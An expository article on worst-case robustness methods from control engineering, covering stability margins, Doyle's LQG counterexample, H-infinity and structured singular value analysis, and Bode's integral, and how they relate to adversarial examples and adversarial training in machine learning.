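# Worst-case robustness methods from control engineering and their use in machine learning

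## Feedback, uncertainty and the worst case

Worst-case robustness methods are mathematical techniques for designing and checking systems whose descriptions are wrong by an unknown but limited amount. Control engineers, who design autopilots, thermostats and chemical plants, developed many of them from the 1970s onward, and statisticians developed others. Machine-learning researchers now use some of these techniques on systems that learn from data.

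The methods address three questions. How bad can the outcome get if every disturbance and every error in the description of the process stays within stated limits? Which inputs, assumptions and data points does the output depend on? Has the process changed since the designer described it?

### The shower as a control system

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a university control course, explains feedback with the example of a person who turns a shower knob and waits for the water to reach the right temperature. The heater and pipes are the *plant*, the system to be controlled. The person's rule for turning the knob is the *controller*, the hand in the water supplies the *measurement*, and a toilet flushing elsewhere in the house is a *disturbance*. Setting the knob from memory and leaving it there is open-loop control, which works only as far as the memory matches how the pipes behave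 now. Adjusting the knob in response to the felt temperature is feedback, or closed-loop control, and it also works in an unfamiliar shower.

Feedback can also introduce instability that the open loop did not have. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback and calls a loop stable when bounded disturbances give bounded errors. For example, in a shower at the end of a long pipe, the water temperature responds late to the tap. A bather who finds the water cold turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up further, and is then scalded.

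Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, put this into one line. Let T be the gap between the felt temperature and the desired one, d the delay in the pipes, and k the strength of the bather's reaction. Then

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d).

The temperature's behavior depends on k·d, the reaction strength multiplied by the delay. If k·d is below 1/e (about 0.37), the temperature approaches its target smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots and then settles. Above π/2, the swings grow. If a bather reacts at a strength of 0.25 per second, the temperature approaches its target smoothly with a one-second delay, overshoots but settles with a four-second delay, and never settles with a seven-second delay.

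Suppose an engineer automates this shower, measures the delay once as four seconds, and picks k = 0.25. Budd's equation with d = 4 is the *nominal model*, the description the engineer designs with, knowing it is only approximately right. The *stability margin* is the size of the smallest model error that makes the loop unstable. Here it is about 2.3 seconds of extra delay, because kd reaches π/2 when the delay is 6.3 seconds.

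### A distribution of errors or a set of them

An engineer can represent uncertainty as a set of possible errors, or as the same set with a probability distribution over it. Parrilo (2019) presents both in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, a lecture for a course on machine learning in deployment.

If the delay is known to be one second on nineteen mornings out of twenty and seven seconds on the twentieth, the engineer can report that the design with k = 0.25 fails on 5% of mornings, and may decide to accept that. An *uncertainty set* gives only the possible values, here any delay from one to seven seconds, without their frequencies. A design passes if the loop is stable for every delay in that range. By this standard k = 0.25 fails and k = 0.2 passes, since 0.2 × 7 is 1.4.

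The safer setting corrects the temperature more slowly when the delay is short. With a one-second delay, the temperature error shrinks to about a third of its starting value in 3.9 seconds when k is 0.2, compared with 2.8 seconds when k is 0.25. Whether the added safety justifies the slower response depends on how serious a failure would be. A bad shower one day in twenty is tolerable. Parrilo gave the example of aviation, where a 99.9% success rate would mean 90 crashes a day among the roughly 90,000 daily flights in the United States. The method also still involves guesswork, because someone has to choose the limits of the set of delays. An eight-second delay, just outside the range, destabilizes the safer setting too.

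When a system has more than one unknown, the worst case can be a combination of values that checking each unknown separately would miss. Slides from the University of Minnesota give a small example, a plant whose simplest form is dx/dt = a·x + b·u, where x is the quantity to hold at zero and u is the command. The nominal values are a = 1 and b = 2, but a may lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1 and b anywhere from 1.7 to 2.6. With the controller u = −0.6x, the loop becomes dx/dt = (a − 0.6b)·x, which is stable when a − 0.6b is negative.

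| a | b | a − 0.6b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (nominal) | 2.0 (nominal) | −0.20 | stable |
| 1.1 | 2.0 (nominal) | −0.10 | stable |
| 1.0 (nominal) | 1.7 | −0.02 | stable |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | +0.08 | unstable |

An engineer who pushed each number to its limit separately would have approved this controller.

Engineers can also choose between designing for average and worst-case disturbances. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, a short history by one of the field's founders, compared the variance of a system's output under random noise of all frequencies with the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the system can magnify the energy of any input. Doyle conceded that the H-infinity norm looks misguided as a description of ordinary noise, because it assumes an adversary who puts all the noise at the system's most sensitive frequency. Engineers accepted it because it let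 them handle noise and model error with one tool.

### Why control engineers turned to robustness

Margins were already an old idea by the 1970s. Engineers who built feedback amplifiers before and during the Second World War routinely read them off graphs. But from about 1960 theorists favoured optimal control, in which the designer writes down a model and a cost function and computes the controller that minimizes the cost. The main version was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which uses a linear model, a quadratic cost function and Gaussian noise. According to MIT's lecture slides *Feedback Control Systems* (2010), the method is attractive because it guarantees a stable loop and the whole procedure is fast and automated. The guarantee assumes, however, that the plant matches the nominal model.

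Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace the change of direction to Michael Athans's laboratory at MIT in 1975, after two disappointing design studies. In one, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulated, moderately rough seas. In the other, on the F-8C Crusader aircraft, the engineers concluded that "common sense pragmatic techniques" had to modify what pure theory produced. The two studies are thin evidence for so large a change, especially since the submarine study was classified, Safonov and Fan rely on remarks by Athans for it, and Safonov took part in the events he describes. But the criticism of LQG also has earlier support. According to Safonov and Fan, Rosenbrock and McMorran had already objected in 1971 that LQG theory did not require an adequate margin when the gains of several loops change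 in all combinations. Engineers went on checking one loop at a time, which is the mistake shown in the table above.

### The regulator's margins

One part of LQG theory, the linear-quadratic regulator, does have large margins. It assumes that sensors measure the whole state x at every moment. The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour; for a moving cart, these are position and velocity. The regulator applies the command u = −Kx, with K chosen to minimize the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q sets the penalty on deviations and the matrix R sets the penalty on effort.

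P. K. Wong, a student of Athans, proved in 1975 that this controller keeps the loop stable if the effect of each command falls by as much as half or rises by any factor, even in all channels at once. A year later, Safonov and Athans showed that the loop also tolerates timing errors of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) states both results as one uncertainty set. If the true response is (1 + δ) times the nominal one, with positive weights the loop is stable for every complex number δ whose real part is at least −0.5.

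The factor of one half is easy to see in the plant with a single state. Left alone, x grows at rate a, so the feedback term bK has to exceed a. Minimizing the cost q·x² + r·u² gives

bK = a + √(a² + b²q/r).

The square root is never smaller than a, so the optimal feedback is at least twice what stability requires, and the loop remains stable even if half of it is lost. For a = 1, b = 2 and equal weights, bK is 3.24, and the loop remains stable until the actuator delivers less than 31% of what the controller commands.

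### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. In the teaching experiments MIT describes, they measure two of the three state components for a magnetically levitated object and only the angle for a propeller arm. Differentiating a position signal to get velocity amplifies its noise, so engineers instead run a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant, feed it the same commands, and keep correcting it with the measurements. The Kalman filter is the version of this estimator with the smallest average squared error for the assumed noise. An LQG controller applies the regulator to the filter's estimate instead of the true state.

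What margins does this combination guarantee? The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." One example was enough to prove it. The plant has two states, both unstable if left alone, and a sensor that measures one of them with noise. The designer picks two numbers: q, the penalty on deviations, and σ, the assumed strength of the noise that drives the plant. These fix the regulator's gain at f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter's gain at g = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the plant respond to commands m times as strongly as the nominal model predicts. Stability requires, among other things, that

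1 + (1 − m)·f·g > 0.

So the loop is lost once m exceeds 1 by 1/(f·g).

| q and σ | f and g | Rise in gain that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% |

With the full state measured and q = 1, the regulator keeps this plant stable for any rise in m and for a fall to 47% of its nominal value. With the estimator in the loop, a 6.25% rise in m makes the system unstable for every choice of q and σ, because f and g are always above 4. When f and g are large, a tiny fall in m also makes it unstable.

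The trouble arises because the filter predicts the effect of each command by assuming that m is 1. If the plant responds slightly more strongly, the estimate drifts away from the true state, and the regulator acts on the wrong estimate. In the formula, the model error m − 1 is therefore multiplied by both gains. Doyle noted that, according to the folklore of the time, raising q or σ improved a loop's sensitivity. A designer who distrusted the model might well have raised one of them for that reason, but here doing so shrinks the margin.

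Doyle's counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. He concluded only that designers have to test the margins of each design, as their predecessors did, and that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might help. In his example, the loop regains almost all of the regulator's tolerance if the designer assumes very strong noise that enters only where the command enters.

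Later verdicts on the regulator were harsher. *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for a graduate seminar, calls its margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", arguing that they vanish once measurements are uncertain. Doyle wrote in 1996 that the guarantees had no practical value and that the notion of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly", but he left the argument for another paper. One reason, which applies even with perfect measurements, is that a margin protects only against the kind of error it measures. A regulator that tolerates a large loss of gain may tolerate very little delay, and pipes, motors and computers all add delay. In the one-state plant, if the penalty on deviations is 10,000 times the penalty on effort, the regulator tolerates a loss of more than 99% of its gain. But it reacts so fast that a sixth of a cycle is very short, and a delay of 8 milliseconds destabilizes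 the loop. With equal penalties, the limit is about 0.4 seconds.

### Terms from machine learning

A control engineer's nominal model describes some other system, but in machine learning the *model* is the system itself, a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them. Developers set these numbers using *training data*, which is a collection of examples, and a *loss*, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training computes the gradient, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The quantity that training lowers is usually the average loss over the examples, so standard training, like LQG design, optimizes for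 the average case.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model get it wrong. An attacker can find one with the same mathematics as training, by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moving the input in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy classifier shows how small alterations to an input can change its label. The classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and chooses a label by whether the total is positive. Changing every input by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 1. This deliberate alteration has about thirty times the effect of the random one, although both change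 each input by the same amount, and random noise would almost never produce it. Adversarial training is meant to remove this weakness by training the model on the worst alterations that a search can find.

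## How control engineers compute a worst case

If a shower's only unknown is a delay, engineers can find the worst case by trying different delays. But an aircraft model can be wrong in ways nobody has listed, for example because the wings bend at frequencies the model leaves out. Control engineers therefore treat the error as an unknown system, assume only a limit on its size, and calculate how strongly the rest of the loop reacts to it.

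### The H-infinity norm

When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller than the input and shifted in time. For example, engineers write the plant dx/dt = −2x + 5u as 5/(s + 2), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. They find its response to a wave of frequency ω by setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The output is 5/√(ω² + 4) times as large as the input.

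With ω in radians per second (6.28 rad/s is one cycle per second), this factor is 2.5 for very slow waves, 1.77 at 2 rad/s and 0.025 at 199 rad/s. The H-infinity norm is the highest value at any frequency, here 2.5. The system also amplifies inputs of every other shape by at most 2.5, if size is measured as the square root of energy.

When a system has several inputs, the size of its output also depends on the direction of the input. Suppose a system turns the pair (u₁, u₂) into (u₁ + 10u₂, u₂). An input of size 1 on the first channel gives an output of size 1, the same input on the second channel gives 10.05, and the worst combination of the two with total size 1 gives 10.10. This maximum is the largest *singular value* of the system's matrix. For a system with several channels, the H-infinity norm is the highest value that the largest singular value reaches over all frequencies.

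### The small gain theorem

An engineer can redraw an uncertain feedback loop as two blocks that feed each other. Block M contains everything known, including the controller, and block Δ contains the error. Each block is stable on its own. George Zames proved in 1966 that the loop is stable if the product of the two blocks' gains is less than 1. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a set of workshop slides, gives a sharper version for linear systems. If the norm of M is at most 1, the loop is stable for every stable Δ with a norm below 1. Otherwise, at least one such Δ destabilizes the loop.

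The proof of the first half uses Nyquist's criterion, a graphical test from the 1930s. The engineer plots the response of the whole loop as a curve in the complex plane, with one point per frequency. When both blocks are stable, the loop is unstable only if this curve passes through or encircles a critical point at distance 1 from the origin. Since M and Δ together shrink every wave, the curve stays inside the circle of radius 1 and can't reach or encircle that point. Informally, a wave gets smaller with each trip around the loop, so it dies out.

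For the second half, suppose M magnifies waves of some frequency ω₀ by more than 1. The engineer builds an error that shrinks those waves by the same factor and delays them until they return in step:

Δ(s) = c · e^(−sτ), with c = 1/|M(jω₀)|.

Here τ is the delay that makes M(jω₀)·Δ(jω₀) equal 1. A wave of frequency ω₀ then returns unchanged after each trip around the loop, so it never dies out. Because c is below 1, this error is in the set the design was supposed to withstand.

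The stability margin is therefore exactly 1 divided by the norm of M, provided that Δ may be any stable system of the given size. According to the NASA slides, engineers can also put the destabilizing error from this construction into a detailed nonlinear simulation to study its effects.

### Two controllers for one plant

The example in the slides models the plant as G = 5/(s + 2). The true plant is G·(1 + WΔ), where Δ has a norm below 1 and the weight W = (s + 2)/(0.01s + 20) sets how large the relative error may be at each frequency. The weight allows an error of 10% for slow signals, 100% at about 20 rad/s and 990% at 199 rad/s. Models commonly become less accurate as signals get faster.

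The known part of the loop, from the model error's output back to its input, is M = −W·T. Here T = GK/(1 + GK) is the *complementary sensitivity*, the closed loop's response to a command, and K is the controller. Both controllers send the plant a signal that is the sum of two terms, one proportional to the present output error and one proportional to that error's running total.

| | Slower controller | Faster controller |
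|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the present error | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiplier on the running total | 2.3 | 54 |
| Frequency up to which the loop responds well | 6 rad/s | 30 rad/s |
| Phase margin | 91° | 76° |
| Norm of W·T | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Smallest destabilizing Δ | 3.3 | 0.70 |

The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, needed to destabilize the loop at the frequency where its gain is 1. The faster controller has a comfortable phase margin, but its weakness is at 199 rad/s, far above that frequency. The error (−0.704s + 0.202)/(s + 0.288), which at 199 rad/s amounts to multiplying by −0.70, makes the loop oscillate indefinitely at that frequency.

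A small vibration missing from the model could produce such an error. The error changes the plant's response at 199 rad/s by seven times its nominal value, but that value is only 0.025, so the change is about 0.175. The slower controller has the opposite problem, since it withstands more than three times the error the engineer asked for. A controller of the same type could respond up to roughly 20 rad/s and still pass.

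### How the structure of the error decides the answer

In a plant with several channels, an arbitrary Δ includes errors that leak one channel's signal into another. Sometimes the hardware makes such leaks impossible. *Structured Uncertainties*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on feedback, shows how much this can matter, using a matrix whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and whose largest singular value is about 250. One matrix with these properties is

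T = [[0.5, 250], [0, 0.5]].

The matrix T describes the closed loop after all signals have settled. A signal in channel 2 appears 250 times larger in channel 1. The loop breaks down when the error Δ makes the matrix I + ΔT impossible to invert, where I is the identity matrix. This happens when the determinant is zero.

| Assumed error | Determinant of I + ΔT | Smallest error that makes it zero |
|---|---|---|
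| The same gain error δ in both channels | (1 + 0.5δ)² | 2 |
| Separate gain errors δ₁ and δ₂ | (1 + 0.5δ₁)(1 + 0.5δ₂) | 2 |
| A leak ε from channel 2 into channel 1 | 1 | none |
| A leak ε from channel 1 into channel 2 | 1 + 250ε | 0.004 |
| Any matrix | varies | 0.004 |

The tiny leak does so much damage because it creates a feedback loop. Channel 1 receives the signal from channel 2 amplified 250 times, and the leak returns 0.4% of the result to channel 2, which restores the signal to its original size.

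The *structured singular value*, written μ, generalizes this. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error of the assumed form that breaks the loop, or 0 if no such error exists. For the matrix above, μ is 0.5 if the error is a common gain and 250 if it may be any matrix. In a system that changes over time, the engineer computes μ at every frequency, and the stability margin is 1 divided by its largest value. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, lists Safonov, Stein, Doyle and Packard as key contributors.

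NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) analyses a plant whose second input feeds into its first output, multiplied by ten. Either channel alone can withstand any change of gain from zero upward, or a delay of up to 1.57 seconds. The margin is almost the same when both channels have gain and timing errors at once. But a matrix error of size 0.196 that couples the first input to the second output destabilizes the loop. The mathematics cannot determine whether that coupling could occur, and the slides leave that judgment to the engineer who knows the hardware.

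In other plants, separate errors alone can destabilize the loop. The simplified spinning satellite in NASA's first set of slides has a margin of 0.0995, and its loop goes unstable if one actuator is 10% stronger than the model assumes and the other is 10% weaker.

Structure also matters when the uncertain quantities are physical constants. Another of NASA's examples has a lightly damped vibration at 13 rad/s, with its frequency and damping each uncertain by 20%. One controller reduces its gain at high frequencies, and a second uses a filter tuned to cancel the vibration at exactly 13 rad/s. The second has the larger phase margin, 65° against 55°. But μ analysis shows that it loses stability when the vibration frequency drops to 12.5 rad/s, a shift of less than 4%, while the first withstands errors of 63%.

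Engineers usually want good performance as well as stability, and they can use the small gain theorem to check both. To check performance, they add an imaginary error that connects the output that should stay small back to the disturbance input. The loop is stable for all imaginary errors smaller than 1 only if the real system's gain never exceeds 1. In a NASA example with two channels, the gain from reference to error is 1.13 for the nominal plant and about 2.16 for the worst plant in the uncertainty set. The loop has a stability margin of 2.2, so it stays stable well beyond the modelled errors. However, its tracking can be almost twice as bad as in the nominal model.

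### Bounds and conservatism

Computing μ means finding the smallest error of the assumed form that destabilizes the system, but a search can settle on one that is not the smallest. MathWorks describes μ as difficult to compute exactly, so its MATLAB tools return a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from a destabilizing error that the search found, and the upper bound comes from a guarantee that no error below a certain size can destabilize the system.

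A change of units can supply that guarantee. Suppose the engineer measures channel 1 of T in units a thousand times larger. The entry of 250 becomes 0.25, and the largest singular value falls from 250 to 0.64. Separate gain errors are percentages, so the change of units does not affect them. The small gain theorem then guarantees that the loop withstands all such errors up to 1/0.64, or 1.56. With units a million times larger, the guarantee rises to almost exactly 2, the true limit. Helmersson's *Robust Multivariable Control* states the condition as DΔ = ΔD, which means the rescaling D must leave every allowed error Δ unchanged. A leak between channels does not meet this condition, and rescaling cannot remove its danger.

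For the vibrating plant with the tuned filter, NASA's bounds on the stability margin are 0.1858 and 0.1874. For the two-channel example, they are 2.213 and 2.217. Both gaps are below 1%, but each problem has only two or three unknowns.

An analysis is *conservative* if it rejects designs that would be safe. A loose upper bound on μ can cause this, but an uncertainty set that is too large can make the analysis far more conservative. An engineer who allowed arbitrary matrix errors in T, when only separate gain errors were possible, would report a tolerance of 0.004 instead of 2. Exaggerating the weight has a similar effect. If the engineer of the plant 5/(s + 2) doubled W at every frequency out of caution, the fastest acceptable loop would respond up to about 10 rad/s instead of 20.

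### Choosing the controller with the smallest worst case

The calculations so far measure the worst case for a finished controller. In 1981 Zames proposed choosing the controller that minimizes the H-infinity norm. This is a *min-max problem*, in which the designer picks the controller whose worst disturbance does the least harm.

Early methods of solving it often produced very complicated controllers. In 1989 John Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published a solution that works directly with the equations for the plant's state. The engineer picks a target γ for the worst-case gain and solves two quadratic matrix equations, called Riccati equations, one for the feedback and one for the estimator, as in LQG control. If both equations have suitable solutions, and the two solutions together satisfy a further condition, formulas give a controller with a worst-case gain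 below γ. Otherwise, no such controller exists. The engineer raises or lowers γ and repeats the calculation to approximate the smallest achievable value.

The plant from the regulator example shows how this works. Add a disturbance w, so that dx/dt = x + 2u + w, and let the sensors measure x exactly, so that only one equation remains. The aim is to keep x and the command u jointly small compared with w. For a target γ, the designer solves

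(4 − 1/γ²)·X² − 2X − 1 = 0

for a positive X and applies u = −Kx with K = 2X. The term 1/γ² represents the adversary. If it is zero, the equation gives the ordinary regulator.

| Target γ | K | Worst-case gain achieved | Delay that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary regulator) | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.41 s |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.34 s |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 s |
| 0.51 | 26.7 | 0.51 | 0.03 s |
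| 0.5 or lower | no solution | | |

Reducing the worst-case gain from 0.59 to 0.51 requires more than six times the feedback, and a delay of 30 milliseconds then destabilizes the loop. As with the regulator's margins, the specification did not cover delay. A designer concerned about delay has to add it to the uncertainty set through a weight like W, which would produce a slower controller.

If the error has a known structure, the designer wants to minimize μ instead of the plain norm. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) describes a method that alternates between two steps. With the controller fixed, the computer finds the change of units that gives the lowest upper bound on μ. With the units fixed, it solves the H-infinity problem for a new controller. Each step is manageable on its own, but the alternation can stop at a controller that is not the best overall.

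### Bode's integral and "Respect the Unstable"

Some limits apply to every controller. The *sensitivity function* S = 1/(1 + GK) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and where it is 2, feedback doubles it. The loop also comes closest to instability where |S| peaks, because 1/|S| is the distance from the Nyquist curve to the critical point. Seiler gives a peak of at most 2 as a typical design target.

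Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the basic restriction on S in 1945. In its modern form it is

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates),

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero up. For a stable plant and controller the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction has to be paid for elsewhere. If feedback halves disturbances over a band 10 rad/s wide, it could magnify them by 26% over another 30 rad/s to balance the account. An unstable plant starts in debt. The formula assumes that the loop's gain eventually falls at least as fast as the square of the frequency rises. Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, proves that the total is lower if the gain falls only in proportion to frequency, as it does in the idealized loops around 5/(s + 2).

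Gunter Stein, who worked at Honeywell and taught at MIT, centred a 1989 lecture on the integral and later published the lecture as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). In it, he compared a control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Stein had designed controls for the F-8 aircraft mentioned earlier. According to *Gunter Stein, control systems and theory expert, dies at 84* (Halpern and Moore, 2026), people at the time labelled his submission the "most conservative" of the candidates, and it was the only one to pass flight tests.

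Stein argued that the dirt cannot be spread in an endlessly thin layer over high frequencies, because the loop would have to follow a precise response over a very wide range of frequencies, and hardware cannot do that. All the digging and piling has to happen below what he called the *available bandwidth*, the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed.

Balancing a stick on a hand shows the effect. A stick of length L with its weight at the top falls at a growth rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Stein put human available bandwidth at about two cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. If a person spreads the penalty evenly, |S| equals e^(πp/12.6) at every frequency below that limit. This is 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. When |S| is 12, a change of only 0.08 in the loop's response is enough to make the person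 drop the stick.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same difficulty. In some flight conditions its pitch error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every eighth of a second. The computers' sampling rate and the bending of the fuselage limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. The designers also wanted good control up to 3 rad/s. With the sensitivity curve that Stein assumed, the integral gives the lowest possible peak as

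e^((π·6 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73.

Stein read about 1.75 off his graph and found a phase margin of at most 35°, whereas military specifications required 45°. Several teams had already used formal design methods on the X-29, but none found an acceptable controller, and they recognized the limit only late and after heated arguments. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. For later aircraft, Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

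His lecture also covered actuator limits, which the H-infinity norm does not measure. A linear model has the same gain for small and large signals, but a real actuator has a maximum output and speed. In the plant dx/dt = x + 2u, if the command u cannot exceed 1 in size, no controller can bring x back once it passes 2. Stein traced the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype in February 1989 to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their speed limits. A redesigned version crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. Stein explained the Chernobyl accident in the same way, saying that the control rods moved too slowly to stop a growing reaction, but he stressed that this simplified account was his own.

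### The dispute over fragile controllers

A controller contains errors too, because engineers round its coefficients and build it from components that drift. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya used examples to argue that controllers designed by H-infinity, μ and other optimal methods can be extremely fragile, meaning that vanishingly small changes in the controller's coefficients destabilize the loop. According to their abstract, this fragility usually also appeared as very poor gain and phase margins.

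One of their plants was (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), which is unstable and initially moves in the wrong direction when it receives a command. The controller was designed to maximize the increase in gain that the loop could withstand, and it achieved a factor of 3.5, but the loop became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08%.

*Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) contains the argument that followed. Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that engineers could fix the problem by changing either the optimization criterion or the way they implement the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three objections.

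*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) recalculated the examples to find how far all coefficients could vary at once, each by the same percentage, before the loop could become unstable.

| Controller | Tolerance by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure | Tolerance found by Moreira and Basilio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum increase in gain, as published | 0.00002% | 0.04% |
| The same, with a calculation error corrected | 0.00009% | 0.14% |
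| H-infinity design with a weight on T | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| μ design for a magnetic suspension | 0.00000000000015% | 6.6% |

The magnetic suspension example shows the flaw in the original measure. Its controller's coefficients range from about a thousand to almost a billion billion. The smallest destabilizing change was about 1,180, nearly all of it in a coefficient of 1,468. That coefficient changed by about 80%, but Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure divided the change by the length of the whole coefficient vector, which the largest coefficients dominate.

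The first controller remains fragile by either measure. Moreira and Basilio attributed this fragility to its optimization criterion, which favored tolerance to rising gain without accounting for falling gain. When they minimized the peak of |S| instead, they got a simpler controller that withstands errors of 14% in its coefficients and keeps the loop stable when the gain falls by up to 25% or rises by up to 50%. This margin is still modest, partly because the plant is unstable and initially responds in the wrong direction, which forces the peak of |S| to at least 3 under any controller.

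Their results refute the most alarming numbers and weaken the case against H-infinity optimization itself. Keel and Bhattacharyya's practical warning holds up better, since a designer who followed the published criterion would have built a controller that fails after a change of less than a tenth of a percent. The warning resembles the lesson of Doyle's LQG counterexample, except that the unmodelled error is in the controller instead of the plant. Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues (1998) proposed a remedy for regulators that measure the full state in *Robust non-fragile LQ controllers*. They added errors in the controller's gains to the uncertainty set and used convex programming, a class of optimization that computers solve reliably, to find gains that tolerate those errors.

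## Training a model against its worst input

Developers of image classifiers, like control engineers, ask how far a limited change to the input can move the output, although a classifier has no feedback loop that could become unstable. A short formula gives the answer for a linear classifier. For a deep network, which passes its input through many layers of simple operations, finding the exact answer usually takes too much computation. Developers instead search for damaging inputs and train the network on the ones they find.

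### The worst case for a linear classifier

If every weight in the earlier toy classifier with 1,000 inputs is now 0.1, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.05, the worst change shifts the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5. Changing each input by 0.05 with random signs typically shifts the total by 0.1 × 0.05 × √1,000, or about 0.16.

With n equal weights, the worst change is √n times as strong as a typical random one. That factor is 32 here, 55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image (3,072 numbers), and 388 for a 224 by 224 one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. Ordinary image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore them. But in a linear model with enough inputs, they add up to a large change in the output.

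The limit on the attacker can take other forms. A *norm* measures the size of a list of numbers, and a *norm ball* is the set of all changes whose norm is at most ε. If the attacker must stay within a norm ball, the largest shift in the total is ε times the *dual norm* of the weights w, which is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ with norm 1. In control terms, the dual norm is the classifier's gain.

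| Limit on the change | Dual norm | Worst shift, 1,000 weights of 0.1 | Worst shift, one weight of 100 and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input changes by more than 0.05 | Sum of absolute weights | 5 | 5 |
| Euclidean length at most 0.05 | Euclidean length of the weights | 0.16 | 5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 0.05 | Largest absolute weight | 0.005 | 5 |

Spreading the score over many small weights protects well against an attacker who can make only a small total change to the inputs, but it gives no protection against one who can change every input by the full 0.05.

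### Robustness as regularization

*Regularization* means adding a penalty on weight size to the training loss, usually to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. For linear models, training against bounded perturbations can be equivalent to adding such a penalty.

Take a linear model whose loss is the absolute error |w·x − y|, and let an attacker change each input by up to ε. The attacker can always push the prediction further from the target y, so the worst-case loss is

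|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Minimizing this is ordinary training with a penalty on ‖w‖₁.

Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret proved a result of this type for least squares in 1997. In their problem, the attacker can change any entries in the matrix of training inputs X, as long as the squares of all the changes add up to at most ρ². If the targets y are exact, the worst-case Euclidean norm of the error vector for weights w is ‖Xw − y‖ + ρ‖w‖, where both norms are also Euclidean.

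Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor did the same in 2009 for support vector machines, classifiers whose loss is zero for every example they get right by a margin of at least 1. Their equivalence requires that the attacker divide one budget among all the examples and that no linear classifier separate the training data perfectly. Because the separation is imperfect, some example has a positive loss even before the attack. An attacker who uses the whole budget c on that example raises the total loss by c times the dual norm of the weights, and no other division of the budget raises it more.

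The equivalence fails for classifiers if the attacker can change every example separately. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked this out for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a constant b, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The penalty is now inside the loss, so it shrinks for examples the model classifies confidently. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 5. The attack raises the loss from 0.7 to 5.0 for an example on the boundary between the classes, but only from 0.00005 to 0.007 for an example with a margin of 10. An ordinary penalty would add 5 in both cases. In deep networks the two methods differ even more. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. A weight penalty with a coefficient a hundred times smaller left the network's error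 on the training data stuck above 5%.

A small example shows what a penalty on ‖w‖₁ does. A model has to predict 1 from one strong input, equal to 1, and 999 weak inputs, each equal to 0.1. It can put a weight of 1 on the strong input and 0 on the others, or make all the weights proportional to the inputs.

| | Strong input only | Weights proportional to inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
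| Typical error if every input has independent noise of size 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Worst error if an attacker changes every input by up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

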